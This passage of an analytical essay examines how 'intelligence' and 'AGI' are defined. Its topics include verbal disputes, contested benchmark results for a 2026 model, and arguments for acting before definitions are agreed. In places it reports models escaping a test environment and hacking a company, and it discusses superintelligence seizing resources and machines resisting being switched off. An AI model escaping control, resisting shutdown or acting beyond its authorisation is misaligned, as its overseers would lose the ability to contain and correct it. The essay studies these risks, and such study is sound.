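Some evidence does support using a single scale. Spearman's correlations are real, so among people a single number does carry information about many abilities. Something similar may hold among AI models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that various capabilities of these models rise together as the amount of computing used in training increases. A single scale might therefore lose fairly little when comparing language models of the same general type. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept this, since they say only that a scale discards a great deal *to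 the extent that* the correlations are weak. There is no good reason to expect strong correlations when comparing a person with a language model.

Rejecting a single scale also doesn't rule out every ranking. On the ten abilities in the AGI score, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on seven and equally well on three. GPT-5 therefore has the higher weighted average under any set of positive weights, and no choice of Model Y can reverse that. This kind of comparison fails when each side is better at something, which is usually the case when one side is a person.

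## Telling disputes about words from disputes about facts

Two people can agree on every score a person and a language model have received and still argue about which is more intelligent. They may be weighing the same abilities differently, or they may only be using "intelligent" to mean different things. They can find out by no longer using the word and seeing what they still disagree about.

### Banning the word

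William James told a story about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. His friends argued over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone knows where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so there is nothing left to discover. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what some word means.

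People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word, so comparing their definitions may not help. Chalmers recommends what he calls the method of elimination:

1. Ban the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a claim, in the words that remain, that the two people still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. As a rough test, settling this claim either way should lead them, if they are reasonable, to agree about the original one.
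3. If there is such a claim, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word, and they can argue about that instead. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

Suppose two people disagree about whether a defendant is a murderer. If they stop using the word "murderer", they will probably still disagree about what he did with a knife. If the dispute is instead about whether Pluto is a planet, the only disagreement left may be over how astronomers should use "planet". That doesn't count at step 2, because it is still a disagreement about the word.

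Chalmers's variant for questions of the form "What is X?" gives each definition its own subscript. Suppose one psychologist says intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and another says it is the ability to learn quickly. They can call these intelligence₁ and intelligence₂ and ask what they still disagree about. They might disagree about which one better predicts success in a new job, and a study could settle that. If they agree about that and everything else, their dispute is only about which ability to call "intelligence".

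Yudkowsky's version comes from the party game Taboo, in which a player must get a partner to say "baseball" without using words such as "bat" or "hit". *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* recounts his argument with Jaron Lanier, who had said on a panel that no machine could be intelligent because it was just a machine. Yudkowsky asked whether that would still be true of a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology and flew to Alpha Centauri. The program would have the same effects whatever Lanier called it.

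A person can play Taboo alone by writing out what they mean each time they would have used the word, which can expose mistakes. The essay first replaces "intelligence" with the ability to achieve goals in many environments. But a gift of ten billion dollars would increase that ability without making anyone more intelligent, so the essay divides the ability by resources, as Yudkowsky does. It then goes back to using "intelligence" as shorthand for the longer phrase. This is convenient, but readers may well forget the phrase and go back to whatever the word meant to them before.

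The method has limits. Whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it, so nobody can show that "the AGI debate" as a whole is verbal. Some disputes are only partly verbal. Agreement can also be merely verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof, because the charge implies that the debate was pointless.

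The method doesn't always work. Two people who disagree about whether mice are conscious may find no more basic terms for stating their disagreement, but Chalmers thinks it can still be real. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks some disagreements about what people ought to do are also of this kind. Most disputes about intelligence are probably not bedrock, since people can describe in other words what they expect an intelligent system to do. But Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who say "AGI" are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul, and banning the term would not help them much.

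A verbal dispute can still matter. If a law or contract uses a word, someone has to decide what the word covers, and people's lives or money may depend on the decision. Chalmers reserves the term "mere verbal dispute" for cases where nothing important depends on the word.

### What people claimed about Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters on 3 September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition. He had been vaguer before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might be the previous one, Astra or the next one. He also said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone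 would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this hadn't happened because people have their own definitions.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He had an interest in saying so. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and that Huang was replying to the head of the firm that built the data centre. None of this makes the claim false, as the article also says, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence. TechSpot (2026) points out that Huang had announced AGI earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. If he was right the first time, AGI could have arrived in September only if he now meant something different by the term.

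The AI researcher Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of such claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026) also found that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says, however, that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which it gives as systems generally smarter than humans. The AGI Society seems to be right, because that is not the charter's wording and Brockman gave no definition of his own in the Stratechery interview. Brockman and Huang both say that AGI is here, but they may mean different things by "AGI".

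The AGI Society then compared Astra's results with tests of general intelligence researchers have proposed over the decades, none of which is generally accepted. The results it lists are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The comparison includes only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

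The AGI Society also warns against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to formalise and check it. People who cite the proof as evidence that "OpenAI has AGI" may be right about the company's research without showing much about Astra.

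### Two scores for one model

Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also started an argument. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and its best score was 62.7 per cent. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories, its best score was 99.9 per cent.

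OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the higher figure and claims the model "saturates" the benchmark. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* replies that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness with reasoning set to maximum, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

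People who disagree about which score is Astra's real one may be using "Astra" to mean either the model with only its own notes or the model together with OpenAI's way of managing its memory. Once they say which they mean, they can accept both numbers. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and it uses the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. A buyer who will use those features has more reason to look at the adapter score.

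Mixing the two scores is a mistake about facts, though. A widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits it published the same comparison without that caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a large improvement on Sol's 7.8. OpenAI had already complained about that harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

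People can still disagree about which harness is fairer to the machine. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. The people who set its human baseline had no scratch pad, but they could remember their earlier thoughts from one move to the next. More testing can't show which conditions an AGI should be able to handle.

### What remains without the word "AGI"

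Subscripts help distinguish the definitions of AGI. AGI₁ is ARC Prize's idea of a system that can acquire any skill a person can, just as efficiently. AGI₂ is Agüera y Arcas's broader idea of a system that can take on tasks nobody directly trained it for. AGI₃ is the system described in OpenAI's charter, which outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

Few people would deny that Astra is AGI₂, but models released years earlier were too. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI₁, because its games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of life. The results that the AGI Society lists are not enough to tell whether Astra is AGI₃, since that would take evidence from across the economy. Someone who says that Astra is AGI₂ and someone who says that it has not been shown to be AGI₁ are not contradicting each other.

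A good deal of disagreement is left, and it falls into different kinds.

| What people say | A question without "AGI" or "intelligence" | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| It makes too many mistakes | How often does it complete a week of unfamiliar office work without a serious error? | Fact |
| It can't learn | Do its errors in a new job fall over six months as a new employee's do? | Fact |
| It only won some games | Do systems that learn closed games quickly also cope with open-ended work? | Fact |
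| It is better than people | Should one compare it with typical people or with experts, and on how many tasks? | Threshold |
| It needed a special harness | Which aids may it use during a test? | Threshold |
| It has no creative spark | How much should originality count compared with speed or accuracy? | Value |

The method can clear up much of the question about learning. Stratechery's interviewer linked AGI to continuous learning and asked whether a model that writes things down already does enough. Brockman replied that whether memory sits in a model's weights (the numbers set by its training) or in a scratchpad is a detail. He cared whether the system could learn from its user and adapt.

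Suppose a firm hires a graduate and also starts using a model that keeps notes. After six months, the firm counts the mistakes each makes with the firm's procedures. If the model has improved as much as the graduate, someone who still denies that it has "learned" may be disagreeing only about the word. If the model's notes became unmanageable after three weeks and it stopped improving, Brockman was wrong to call the storage a detail. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which is a reason to run such a trial, though Astra is a newer model.

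Reliability is also a factual question, and so far the evidence on it is thin. Axios noted at the launch that it remained to be seen how well Astra would handle advanced real-world work without critical errors. A score of 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench doesn't mean the model would fail at 59 per cent of somebody's job, because the benchmark's tasks aren't a random sample of that job. Trials on real work would give a better estimate.

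Even perfect data on reliability would not settle how reliable a machine must be to count as intelligent. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a comment in *Nature* in 2026, months before Astra, that existing AI was already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. They pointed out that nobody expects a person to be perfect, or to master every subject, before calling that person generally intelligent. This is a good objection to a threshold that no human could meet, but it doesn't refute Bach's demand that a machine learn from far less text, since people do meet that standard. Bach could agree with Chen and his colleagues about what the models can do and how much text they needed, and still set a different standard for intelligence.

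Other thresholds are just as much a matter of choice. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the threshold for each game level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In its adapter runs, Astra used fewer actions on 96 per cent of levels. If ARC Prize had used the best player's count instead, that percentage would have been the same or lower, without any change in Astra. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten difficult tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. No experiment could show that the right number is eight rather than seven, although one could argue that eight is more useful for some purpose.

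Disagreements about values often sound like factual ones. A panel of experts could test part of Goertzel's complaint that Astra lacked a creative spark by judging whether the model's ideas were new to them. Whether originality matters more than doing familiar work quickly is a question of values, and a company with a backlog of invoices may answer it differently from a mathematician.

How cautious to be with a powerful model is also partly a question of values. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution and predicting that voluntary slowdowns would become common. He and Huang could agree on whether to call Astra AGI and still disagree about how fast to build its successor. That disagreement is partly about facts, such as how well developers can monitor their models, and partly about how much risk people should accept.

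### One claim under several definitions

J. E. Aguilera Briones applied a more formal procedure in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). He sorted definitions of AGI into five families by what they count as an achievement, and added a sixth position that rejects any threshold. He then used all six to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they do better than a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He reconstructed this claim from arguments made between 2023 and 2025 rather than quoting anyone. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025 sources, so he was not judging Astra.

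| Family | His verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Better performance than people | Can pass, if one accepts the choice of tasks |
| Economic substitution | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| Levels of AGI | Only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | Does not pass |
| Skill acquisition | Does not pass |
| No threshold | Refuses to say yes or no |

His most useful finding is that the psychometric definition and the claim use the phrase "well-educated adult" differently. The definition requires a system to match this adult across the whole range of abilities, while the claim requires only that it win on many separate tasks. The claim therefore sounds as demanding as the definition but requires much less. Anyone who accepts the claim has in effect chosen the easier standard, perhaps without noticing.

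Aguilera Briones also graded the families as high, partial or low on five criteria: whether one can turn the definition into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it specifies how autonomous a system must be, whom or what it compares the system with, and whether its threshold is stable over time. The performance family got one "partial" and four "lows". The psychometric and skill-acquisition families each got three "highs" and two "partials". He also recorded who wrote each definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. In his view, an author's stake in the verdict affects whether a definition is fit to be a public standard, but doesn't make the definition false.

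Aguilera Briones alone selected the definitions, wrote the criteria, reconstructed the claim and assigned every grade, and he says that other people still need to repeat the scoring. He got a similar split when he regrouped the definitions in a second way, but he acknowledges that a regrouping by the same author is not an independent test. The grades also depend on his purpose, which was to find definitions that can settle public disputes, so it is unsurprising that vague ones did badly. Somebody who wanted an early warning of danger might reasonably prefer a looser definition that gives more false alarms.

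The different verdicts are more reliable than the grades, since anyone can check them by applying the definitions, but they can go out of date. He judged that the claim failed under the skill-acquisition definitions partly because the best competition entry of 2025 had solved only 24 per cent of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Astra's results on the newer games make that evidence much weaker, although ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra AGI.

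### Whether intelligence is essentially contested

Some philosophers would say that this disagreement will never end. W. B. Gallie introduced the idea of an essentially contested concept in 1956, with art and democracy among his examples. He set seven conditions for such a concept, and intelligence meets some of these conditions better than others.

- *It praises.* The concept names an achievement that people value. Intelligence clearly meets this condition, since "unintelligent" is an insult.
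- *It is complex.* The achievement has several parts. Memory, reasoning and learning are all plausible parts of intelligence.
- *People can rank the parts differently.* Burt and Stoddard did so when they disagreed about whether moral and emotional qualities belong to intelligence.
- *It is open.* New circumstances can change what counts, in ways that nobody could have predicted. Language models have done this to intelligence.
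- *The rivals know they are rivals.* Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and uses the word against them. This is true of researchers, though many ordinary speakers have never thought about it.
- *They share an exemplar.* All sides accept the authority of some original example and claim to be following it.
- *Competition helps.* The continuing dispute plausibly preserves or improves what was valuable in the example.

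Gallie needed the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, where people use the same word for unrelated things. If two groups of artists both claim to be continuing one great tradition, they have a common subject to disagree about, which they might otherwise lack.

The obvious exemplar for intelligence is a capable human being. The educated-adult standard relies on this exemplar, but Legg and Hutter's formula does not, because a researcher who adds up rewards over all computable environments isn't claiming to carry on what is best in human thought. Competition between rival tests has probably improved them, but it is hard to say what original achievement they have preserved. Aguilera Briones thinks that intelligence meets several of Gallie's conditions but leaves open whether it has a shared exemplar.

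Gallie's description therefore fits intelligence in people fairly closely, and better than it fits intelligence in machines. This is mildly encouraging, because where people share no exemplar, some of what looks like deep conflict is probably ordinary confusion that they can clear up by saying what they mean.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put more weight on the conflict. As Aguilera Briones describes their critique, they argue that intelligence is value-laden, and that people disagree about AGI because they disagree about which abilities matter and which futures are worth building. They don't see this lack of agreement as a defect. On this view, whoever chooses a benchmark makes that judgement for everyone who relies on the score.

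This is surely right about the choice of a test. A company that defines AGI by profit and a researcher who defines it by efficient learning want different things, and more data won't reconcile them. But a test's results don't depend on what anyone wants. Somebody who thinks ARC's games measure nothing worthwhile must still accept that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness. Whether a model with a file of notes keeps improving at a job for six months is also a question of fact.

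Chalmers points out that words carry associations, so people have good reasons to argue about what a word *ought* to mean even after they agree on the facts. "AGI" now attracts money and public attention, so a company benefits if others accept its use of the term. People who object may agree with the company on the facts but believe the word will mislead investors or voters.

### The AI effect

Supporters of AI often complain that sceptics keep changing the test, and that people stop regarding an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. This complaint is known as the AI effect. Musser describes how the field redrew the boundary between people and machines after programs mastered chess and Go, and again after chatbots arrived. He adds that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase that boundary.

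Some changes of this kind are reasonable. Many people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to play excellent chess, because chess seems to demand so much thought from people. Then Deep Blue beat the world champion, even though it could do nothing except play chess. People who stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that it was a bad test. The change would be suspicious if they could not say what was wrong with the test.

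Checking what people said beforehand helps to tell these cases apart. When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it stated that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it didn't change its position when Astra came close to a perfect score. It had also predicted that machines would keep needing more actions than people, and after Astra's runs it reported that machines could now match or beat the human baseline.

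Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had helped write the definition based on an educated adult but answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which Forrester thinks look more like superintelligence. But nobody seems to have published a score for Astra on the educated-adult test, and the ten tasks came from a bet Marcus had already made. The charge would be strong if Astra had passed the first test and Marcus had then switched to the second. Still, a critic with two tests can always cite the harder one, and Marcus would be easier to hold to account if he said which he would accept as decisive.

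Enthusiasts can change the standard for intelligence too, usually by lowering it. Huang announced AGI twice in one year on different grounds, and he never gave a definition that anyone could have used to show he was wrong. Raising or lowering the standard doesn't change the facts, and Deep Blue's chess wins are the same now as when people called chess a test of intelligence.

### Irving's region

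Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to a region whose borders matter more as one gets closer. Someone driving from Edinburgh to the Alps can head south-east for hundreds of miles, and it would be silly to delay the trip to settle which foothills count as Alps. The question may matter near the mountains, for instance if the driver's insurance does not cover the Alps.

The comparison explains why an old and fairly academic argument has become so heated. Twenty years ago, no existing machine met any common definition of AGI, so people could save time by using the term for a direction of research without agreeing where it led. Now the same model can meet some definitions but not others, so using the term without defining it causes misunderstandings.

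But being close to a border matters only if something changes there. A driver's insurance may end at a border, but the ice on the road doesn't begin there, so a driver worried about ice should look at the road. Definitions of AGI also put the border in different places. Astra easily meets Agüera y Arcas's definition but is not known to meet ARC Prize's, and making one definition more precise would not settle whether a system meets the others. With AI near all of these borders, people need to say which one they are asking about and what they expect to change when a system crosses it.

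## Weighing the argument for acting before intelligence is defined

Some people want to slow AI down, others want to adopt it faster, and others want everyone to stop talking about AGI and deal with the systems that already exist. All of them can say that nobody should wait for a definition of intelligence, and they can all use the same argument:

1. People will not agree on what intelligence is before the next AI systems are in use.
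2. What those systems do will not depend on whether people have agreed.
3. So anyone who waits for agreement accepts whatever happens in the meantime.
4. What happens in the meantime will be worse unless people take a certain action, and that action is worth its cost.
5. So people should take that action now.

A century of disagreement supports the first step. The second is hard to dispute, except that a company may design a system to fall outside a law's definition. But the first three steps give no reason to prefer one action to another. Knowing that nobody will agree on a definition doesn't help anyone decide whether to buy a military drone or ban it without a prediction of what the drone is likely to do. The fourth step has to supply that prediction, and each group makes a different one.

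### The forest fire and the missing alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence. On the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a page called *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand the chemistry. They treat "intelligence" as a label for something people have observed but don't yet understand well. Humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none, so there is a real difference between them, whatever philosophers call it. People also made fire long before they could explain combustion, and Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are building intelligent machines in much the same way.

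The comparison to a forest fire is a good defence of the second step. But a person in such a fire can see the flames and knows that they kill, whereas some people doubt that AI will become dangerous. Choosing what to do also takes some understanding. A cook who throws water on burning oil spreads the flames, and would have done better to wait a few seconds and think. But the cook only needs to know that water spreads burning oil, and doesn't need a definition of combustion.

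Yudkowsky and Soares make their case over four chapters of the book rather than resting it on the comparison. They argue that superintelligent machines would pursue ends nobody intended and would do better by taking resources people need to survive. They also argue that the machines could build their own infrastructure and quickly make the world uninhabitable. These claims are the fourth step in the case for restraint, and a reader can dispute any of them without using the word "intelligence".

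Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, had made a more modest case in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). He was answering experts who rejected the term "human-level AI" and so would not say when it might arrive. One of them, Pat Hayes, a past president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had called the question unanswerable. Muehlhauser replied that people had been discussing self-driving cars since the 1930s without settling what counts as one. The term might cover a car that followed a buried cable, a modified 1955 Studebaker that braked for obstacles by itself but needed each turn programmed in advance, or a 1995 car that drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States. The vagueness does not seem to have held engineers back much, and he was glad that nobody had waited for a precise definition before discussing the subject seriously.

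Engineers could develop self-driving cars without an agreed definition of "self-driving" partly because they had exact measures of performance. Muehlhauser notes that they tracked accident rates, speed, how often the cars got stuck and how long they ran unassisted. A lower accident rate is an improvement whatever "self-driving" means. The example therefore supports working without an agreed definition only where progress can be measured. Muehlhauser also accepts that a term is useless if it carries no information, and he adopts Yudkowsky's working definition of intelligence, optimization divided by resources.

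His examples, which include numbers and the square root of minus one, are all successes. Eighteenth-century chemists also did careful work on phlogiston, a substance they thought burning things gave off, but it did not exist. A vague term need not prevent progress on something real, but his examples do not show that other vaguely defined things are real.

Someone could accept all this and still plan to act later, when AGI is clearly close. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argues that there will be no such moment. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. As Yudkowsky reports it, students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted 10 per cent of the time. He thinks the second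 group had enough evidence but did not want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet people leave the building when it rings because they know everyone else has heard it too.

Yudkowsky expected every sign of AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke that may or may not mean a fire. Experts can be badly wrong even about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes Yudkowsky's conclusion, "You can either act despite that, or not act." He did not mean this to settle which action to take, and the signs would be just as uncertain if the danger were never going to arrive. His essay is also more about timing than definition. People who agreed that AGI meant a system earning $100 billion could still disagree about whether it was two years away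 or thirty.

The argument over Astra in September 2026 mostly fits his prediction. But people can respond to an alarm about something other than AGI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People could recognise the escape without deciding whether the models were AGI. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called it a "warning shot" that the US government must not ignore.

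### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Part of the case for restraint does seem to depend on what intelligence is. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It would design a machine better than itself, which would design a better one still. He called this an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, writes that people need a better understanding of intelligence to determine whether this could happen. Later in the paper, he restates the argument without using the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it is a single, measurable thing.

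He replaces it with two abilities, G and H, and three conditions:

- People can create systems that have more of G than people do.
- G amplifies itself, meaning that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, which is an ability people care about.

If these hold, and nothing such as a war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it, G will explode and so will H. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning.

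The second condition is the hardest to establish. If each generation of systems is 10 per cent better than the last, the forty-ninth will be more than a hundred times better than the starting point. Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5, and so on. The total improvement then never exceeds about 21 per cent. Records of how much each generation of systems speeds up work on the next might show which of these will happen, but an agreed definition of intelligence would not.

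The choice of scale also matters, because a quantity that grows explosively on one scale may grow slowly on a logarithmic one. Chalmers admits this and asks for a measure close to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. For programming, one could measure the time a system takes to finish a fixed job, which at least has a meaning outside the argument.

Which abilities would increase along with G is also a factual question. Chalmers finds a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, and warns that abilities which go together in people may not do so in machines. The link only has to hold within some type of system that people could build, which makes the condition easier to meet. Even if it holds, an explosion might be good or bad. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits and the end of the human race among the dangers. His restatement removes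 a reason for waiting, but anyone who wants to restrain AI still has to argue that the dangers are likely enough to justify restraint.

### Hurrying to adopt AI, and dropping the term AGI

Armed forces have been planning for AI without settling what intelligence is. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, predicted that roughly a third of advanced militaries would be robotic within ten to fifteen years. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites his prediction alongside other plans and statements from the period. Japan's defence ministry had decided to retire its attack and observation helicopters, adopt uncrewed systems and manage with a thousand fewer people. Venture capitalists were strongly urging the US defence secretary to adopt new technology faster. Zhu Song-Chun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, had called AGI "the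 global strategic high ground of technology and industrial development".

The usual argument for such urgency is that rivals will not wait. An opponent who does not care how intelligence is defined will build autonomous weapons anyway, so a country that waits for a definition may have to face those weapons with none of its own. Executives can make the same argument about competitors.

A rival's hurry shows only what the rival believes. It is a reason to hurry too only if early adopters gain a lasting advantage that latecomers can't copy cheaply. If the rival's drones fail as soon as someone jams their signals, the country that waited has saved money and learned from the rival's failure. Yudkowsky and Soares would raise a more basic objection, because they think nobody could control a superintelligence, including the country that built it first. If they are right, a rival's speed is a reason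 to seek a treaty. A general who wants to race and an activist who wants a ban may therefore mean the same thing by "superintelligence" but disagree about whether the winner could control it.

Other people conclude that governments should drop the term AGI. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praises the White House's AI Action Plan for leaving it out. It calls AGI an arbitrary term with no bearing on the main questions about how to develop and deploy AI, and asks for evidence-based strategies for deployment and adoption. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, shows how much the term's meaning can change within a single conversation. The journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, first described AGI as a system that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, only better. Salvaggio points out that the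 definition they later appeared to settle on, "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs", could also describe a calculator.

Salvaggio co-wrote *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal* (2025), which urges researchers to give up AGI as their guiding aim. He describes a trap called "generality debt", in which people put off decisions because they expect a future general system to make them. Some experts, for example, accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will solve the climate crisis. He wants policymakers to set specific goals instead, which would still require them to define the problem they want to solve.

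He cites an AAAI survey of 475 AI researchers to show that AGI is not imminent. In it, 76 per cent thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But if AGI is as ill-defined as he says, the researchers may have been answering different questions. They also answered before the models of 2026 existed. A safer basis for his advice is that work on specific problems is useful no matter when AGI arrives.

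| Proposed action | Further claim about consequences | Evidence that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain AI | More capable systems will pursue ends that nobody intended, and people will not be able to stop them | Developers reliably controlling systems of increasing ability |
| Adopt AI faster | Early adopters gain a lasting advantage that others can't cheaply copy | Early systems failing in use, or latecomers catching up easily |
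| Drop the term AGI and deal with present systems | Attention to AGI crowds out more useful work | A serious danger that only people planning for future systems prepared for |

These proposals conflict less than they seem to, at least in the short run. Anyone who attends to current systems, as CNAS does, now has to think about models escaping, because the models that broke out of OpenAI's test environment were current systems. People who talk about superintelligence worried about this long before it happened.

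### Whether the risk argument uses one word for two things

The objections so far concern what is likely to happen. Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a logical objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, and they say explicitly that it is more than a complaint about undefined terms. They reconstruct the standard argument for restraint from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together these are supposed to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction.

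The philosophers Müller and Cannon think each premise is true, but in a different sense of "intelligence". The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. An argument fails if its main word changes meaning between premises. For example, "banks lend money" and "rivers have banks" do not imply that rivers have something that lends money.

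Müller and Cannon think that using one sense of intelligence throughout doesn't save the argument. A system with general intelligence could do what people do, including reflecting on its goals and sometimes changing them for ethical reasons, so they doubt it could have just any goal. A system with only instrumental intelligence might play superb chess but never consider anything beyond the board, in which case it would be no threat. To become a threat, it would have to realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can realise this would never realise that some things matter more than winning.

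In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) responds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A machine whose goal is to win has an obvious reason to consider its off switch, but no similar reason to change its goal. If a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible is prompted to consider preserving ecosystems instead, its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

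Such a machine could understand human ethics and still conclude that killing everyone is not bad, because it judges outcomes by paperclips. Häggström allows that it would change its goal in unusual cases. For example, if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first adopted a new goal, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for agreeing, the first would agree for the sake of the paperclips.

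Patrik Lindenfors, a biologist, asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it acted on this, paperclips had never really been its final goal. He admits that the reply is a little circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals. He also says that his reasoning would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled it to act on them. He doubts that all three hold. Even if they did, people might not be safe, because the true morality might call for turning all matter, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested an intermediate possibility, in which a machine that reflects on its goals ends up with one of several stable sets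 of goals. Developers would then have to start the machine near a good one.

Müller and Cannon refute any version of the argument that shifts from one sense of "intelligence" to the other. Häggström shows that the argument can be made without this shift. It is then valid, but its premises may still be false. Machines able to escape control might never exist, or might never have stable goals. He concludes from his analysis only that the risk is above zero, which would not justify a costly policy. His own estimate, roughly 10 per cent over the next hundred years, rests on arguments he makes in a separate book.

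The remaining disagreement is about whether a system that plans well enough to resist being turned off would also give up a harmful goal after thinking about it. That is a question about how machines would behave, and an agreed definition of intelligence would not answer it. Müller and Cannon found the problem by giving the two senses of "intelligence" separate subscripts, which did not require anyone to agree on the right sense. They also accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design it or use it badly. A government that wants to prevent such damage has a reason to act whichever side is right about extinction.

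### Testing a system that has no stated purpose

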